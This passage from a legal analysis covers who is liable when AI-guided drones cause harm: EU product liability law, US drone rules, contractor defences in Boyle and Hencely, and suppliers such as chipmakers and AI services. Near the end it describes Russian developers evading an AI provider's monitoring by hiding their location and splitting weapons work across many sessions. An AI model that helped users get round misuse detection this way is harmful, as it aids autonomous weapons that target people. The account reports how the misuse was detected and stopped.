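The pedestrian could probably win against the drone's manufacturer without discussing the landing program, because a battery that dies on an ordinary flight in mild weather is an obvious malfunction. The landing program worked as designed when it chose a footpath, so that choice is not an obvious malfunction. To win against the software company, she would need either to see the penalties or to persuade the court that the program was too complex for her to prove the defect and that a defect was nevertheless likely. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make this last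 presumption easier to obtain, but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows it.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the best scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The company's own ignorance is not enough. If the program mistook pedestrians for bollards when the sun was low, anyone could have discovered the defect by flying the drone at sunset. The defence is stronger when an error depends on a rare combination of conditions that no tester had reason to try. Courts will have to decide how much testing to assume when judging whether a defect was discoverable.

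Countries may abolish this defence. Finland plans to keep excluding it, while Germany allows it except for genetically engineered products. The same claim could therefore succeed in Finland but fail in Germany.

### Countries that have adopted the directive

All 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Some will have caught up during the autumn.

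If a country misses the deadline, a victim normally can't rely on the directive directly against a company. Judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. The victim may also be able to claim compensation from the state for implementing the directive late, but that is a poor substitute for a disclosure order in the original case.

Northern Ireland also has to adopt the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Great Britain does not, and its product liability law dates from 1987. The Law Commission acknowledges that product liability for aircraft that rely on AI may need further work. Until Parliament changes the law, the footpath case could be easier to prove in Northern Ireland than in Great Britain.

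The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have given people suing over someone's fault, rather than a defective product, access to evidence about high-risk AI systems, and it would have let courts presume that a proven fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal makes little difference to the pedestrian, who can rely on strict liability up to the German limit. It matters more for mid-air collisions and financial losses, where claimants still have to prove fault under each country's rules.

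### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

Aviation safety rules set out who has which duties, and a breach of a safety duty is good evidence of negligence, although the rules don't determine who compensates an injured pedestrian. Under Part 107, the current American rules, most commercial operators must keep the drone in sight of a pilot or a chain of observers unless they obtain an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. After an accident, lawyers can begin by examining what the pilot saw and did.

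In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) says the rules would replace a patchwork of waivers and exemptions and cover deliveries, farming, surveying and similar work at low altitude. Drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), compared with 55 pounds now, according to the drone-data company AirData, but could not carry people.

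The proposal moves most duties from an individual pilot to an organisation. The company would need a permit or certificate and would appoint a supervisor responsible for the whole operation. Other staff would oversee the flights without steering by hand. If a drone came down on a footpath, the company could no longer blame the accident on one pilot's lapse, because nobody would have been flying the drone in the usual sense. Lawyers would look at battery inspections, staff training and the choice of route.

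Part 108 would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to these drones in some circumstances, with exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. If an old aeroplane without a transmitter collided with a drone, the aeroplane's pilot might therefore have broken the right-of-way rule.

Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. The White House began reviewing it on 10 July and was still doing so on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA had reopened public comment on the right-of-way provisions in January, and Congress's auditors later found gaps in its plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

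The EU's 2019 drone regulation calls a flight autonomous only if the remote pilot is unable to intervene. It does not allow autonomous flights in its lowest-risk category. An operator normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment to make such flights, and must assign each of the pilot's tasks to someone in the organisation.

The UK inherited the same definition, and the Law Commission recommends keeping it. A person who watches ten drones fly themselves and could redirect any of them is therefore the remote pilot of all ten. This keeps a named person responsible, but that person can be responsible for more drones than anyone could watch. The Law Commission accepts that flying several drones at once would need extra safeguards, and wants the law to state clearly that one person may pilot several if the regulator permits it.

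If nobody can intervene, the Law Commission would move some of the pilot's duties to the operator but leaves others undecided. It also wants clear rules on who is responsible before, during and after a switch between piloted and autonomous flight. In the footpath case, for example, if the radio link failed ten seconds before the battery did, the pedestrian's lawyers would need to know whether the pilot's duties had already passed to the company.

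### Makers of military drones

American companies that build weapons have a defence that delivery companies lack. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is protected from a claim over a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers. The Court restated these conditions in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026).

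Suppose an American military drone mistakes a bread van for an army lorry, and the driver's family sues the company that trained the detector. The Pentagon may have specified that the detector must find 90% of army lorries, but it could hardly have specified the millions of learned numbers that make the detector confuse this van with one. In *Boyle*, the court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity and leaves the construction to the manufacturer. That manufacturer gets no protection from liability if it leaves out a safety feature. A detector that the government bought on performance alone looks much more like the air conditioner than the helicopter escape hatch at issue in *Boyle*.

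The company's defence is stronger if the Pentagon tested that exact version, saw how often it flagged civilian vans and accepted that rate. The condition about warnings then gives the company a reason to report bad results, because it would lose the protection if it hid them.

Contractors have also relied on a rule that bars claims against the United States over the combat activities of its forces in wartime. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Some families sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims, holding that the combat rule protected the companies too.

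*Hencely* makes such broad protection doubtful. In 2016, a Taliban operative working under the military contractor Fluor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan, badly injuring a soldier, Winston Hencely. The Army found that Fluor had not supervised the man as instructed. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Hencely could sue, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. It said the combat rule does not itself cover contractors and that working in a war zone gives them no blanket protection.

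The decision still leaves military suppliers with considerable protection. If a commander knowingly sent a drone over a busy market, a claim against the drone's maker for the result would in effect be a challenge to the commander's choice, and a court might well dismiss it. A claim that the maker had secretly skipped required tests would have a much better chance.

State immunity often prevents the bread van driver's family from suing the army. American law bars claims against the government that arise abroad, and the International Court of Justice held in 2012 that a state is immune in foreign courts for what its armed forces do during an armed conflict. Ukraine's Supreme Court has refused Russia that immunity since 2022, but Ukrainian judgments are hard to enforce elsewhere. Victims therefore have a strong reason to sue companies, which do not normally share a state's immunity.

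The EU's Product Liability Directive contains no general exemption for weapons, but courts have not yet decided how much safety a bystander in a war is entitled to expect from a weapon.

### Should weapons companies pay?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies that build autonomous weapons to be liable, and objects that the Geneva text gives them no responsibility while they guard their commercial secrets. The best argument for liability is that the company knows which images it trained the detector on and which tests it left out. A soldier at the front can't check either, and the army that bought the drone may have seen only a summary. If the company has to pay for mistakes that better training would have prevented, it has a reason to prevent them.

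In *Hencely*, Justice Samuel Alito argued in a dissent joined by two other justices that a contractor on trial will blame the military, demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath, so a jury will end up judging decisions about how to fight a war. A drone maker would probably argue that its software was safe enough for the area it was designed for, and that the commander had used it somewhere else. The jury could not decide whether this was true without examining the commander's orders.

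Companies would also pass on the cost. If a supplier expects to pay $3 million in claims over 1,000 drones, it can add $3,000 to the price of each, and the taxpayer ends up compensating the victims. Soon after the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to rethink their pricing. Makers would still have a reason to improve safety, because one with a better detector could charge less, and an army comparing two drones would see part of the risk to civilians in the price. The greater danger is that good suppliers might leave the market because they can't estimate the claims at all.

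The case for holding a company liable is strongest where the company made the decision and the army couldn't check it, as with training data, hidden test failures and faulty updates. It is weak where the army had accurate information and chose the target, search area and search time itself. A rule that protected suppliers only if they disclosed their test results would match this division fairly closely and would be similar to the rule in *Boyle*.

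Criminal law is harder to apply to companies. The International Criminal Court can try only people, so a prosecutor there would have to charge a manager or an engineer. Iwan-Sojka (2024), in *Responsibility of war industry for lethal autonomous weapons systems*, treats states, companies and individuals as participants in a single war industry and asks whether companies that develop such weapons have their own duties under international law. Her approach includes designers, testers and exporters, who are easy to overlook if lawyers consider only the soldier who used the weapon.

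### Suppliers further up the chain

Farm robots and warehouse cameras can use the same kind of Nvidia computer as the Zaporizhzhia drone. Investigators could read the drone's code because it was unencrypted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The computer ran the programs its users gave it, so it wasn't defective, and the victims' families have no product liability claim against Nvidia.

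They would have to show that Nvidia had helped the attackers unlawfully, which depends mainly on what the company knew. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had sold the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The pesticide was an ordinary commercial product, but Tesch was guilty because he knew that the SS was using it to kill people. Working for the firm was not enough for guilt, and the court acquitted one of its technicians, who had no influence over the sales.

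Knowing that some customers will misuse a product is a much weaker basis for liability. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided traffickers by supplying dealers, some of whom the makers allegedly knew were selling illegally. Mexico had not shown that the makers took part in particular crimes or wanted them to succeed. A chip maker that sells millions of computers through distributors is even further removed from any one attack.

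In December 2025 a group of Ukrainian victims sued in Texas, alleging that Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and a distributor had carelessly let restricted chips reach Russian weapons makers through resellers. The victims don't need to prove that anyone wanted the attacks to happen, but they have to persuade a court that a chip maker owes a duty of care to people abroad whom a foreign army attacks. Their case would be stronger if the companies had received specific warnings. For example, if investigators traced three recovered computers to one reseller and told the manufacturer, it would find later sales to that reseller much harder to excuse than earlier ones.

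A company that provides AI as an online service knows more about how its product is used, and has more control over that use, than a chip maker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes developers in Russia, probably freelancers, who used its Claude models to write and test software for a group of attack drones. They designed the system to choose targets, including people, and attack without human approval. Anthropic does not serve Russia, and the developers disguised their location. They began the project in mid-May 2026. Anthropic discovered it during an internal investigation and banned the accounts by August at the latest.

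Anthropic thinks the developers were not a state body. They claimed to have Russian government funding, but Anthropic could not verify this. The company has an interest in showing that its monitoring works, and outsiders can't see the conversations. But its account also includes facts that reflect badly on the company, since the developers had weeks or months of help before the ban. There is no reported link between their software and the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

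| Supplier | What it can usually learn about the use | What it can do after supply |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a general-purpose computer | Little, unless someone traces a recovered device | Stop selling to a particular buyer or reseller |
| Publisher of a freely downloadable AI model | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Provider of an online AI service | The requests, though customers may disguise their purpose | Refuse requests, close accounts, warn authorities |
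| Company that trains a detector for a weapon | The purpose, and often the test results | Correct the model, warn the army, withhold updates |

This kind of control is a good reason to expect more of an AI service than of a chip maker, but customers can make it hard to exercise. Anthropic says that weapons developers split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the work's purpose. Of the nine accounts it linked to the Russian group, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. A program that keeps a drone level looks much the same whether the drone will carry a parcel or a bomb, so a provider that blocked every suspicious request would also turn away many builders of delivery drones.

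A rule that punished suppliers only for what they knew would discourage monitoring, just as it can discourage drone testing. Courts could avoid this by asking what a reasonable provider of the same service would have looked for. Closer monitoring also has a drawback, because the provider has to examine the work of many customers who have done nothing wrong.

A provider would have a good defence to a negligence claim if it closed an account within a day of finding a weapons project, but not if it waited for the subscription to run out. Closing the account doesn't undo the help already given. The Russian developers, for example, had saved the code in their own files, where Anthropic could not reach it.
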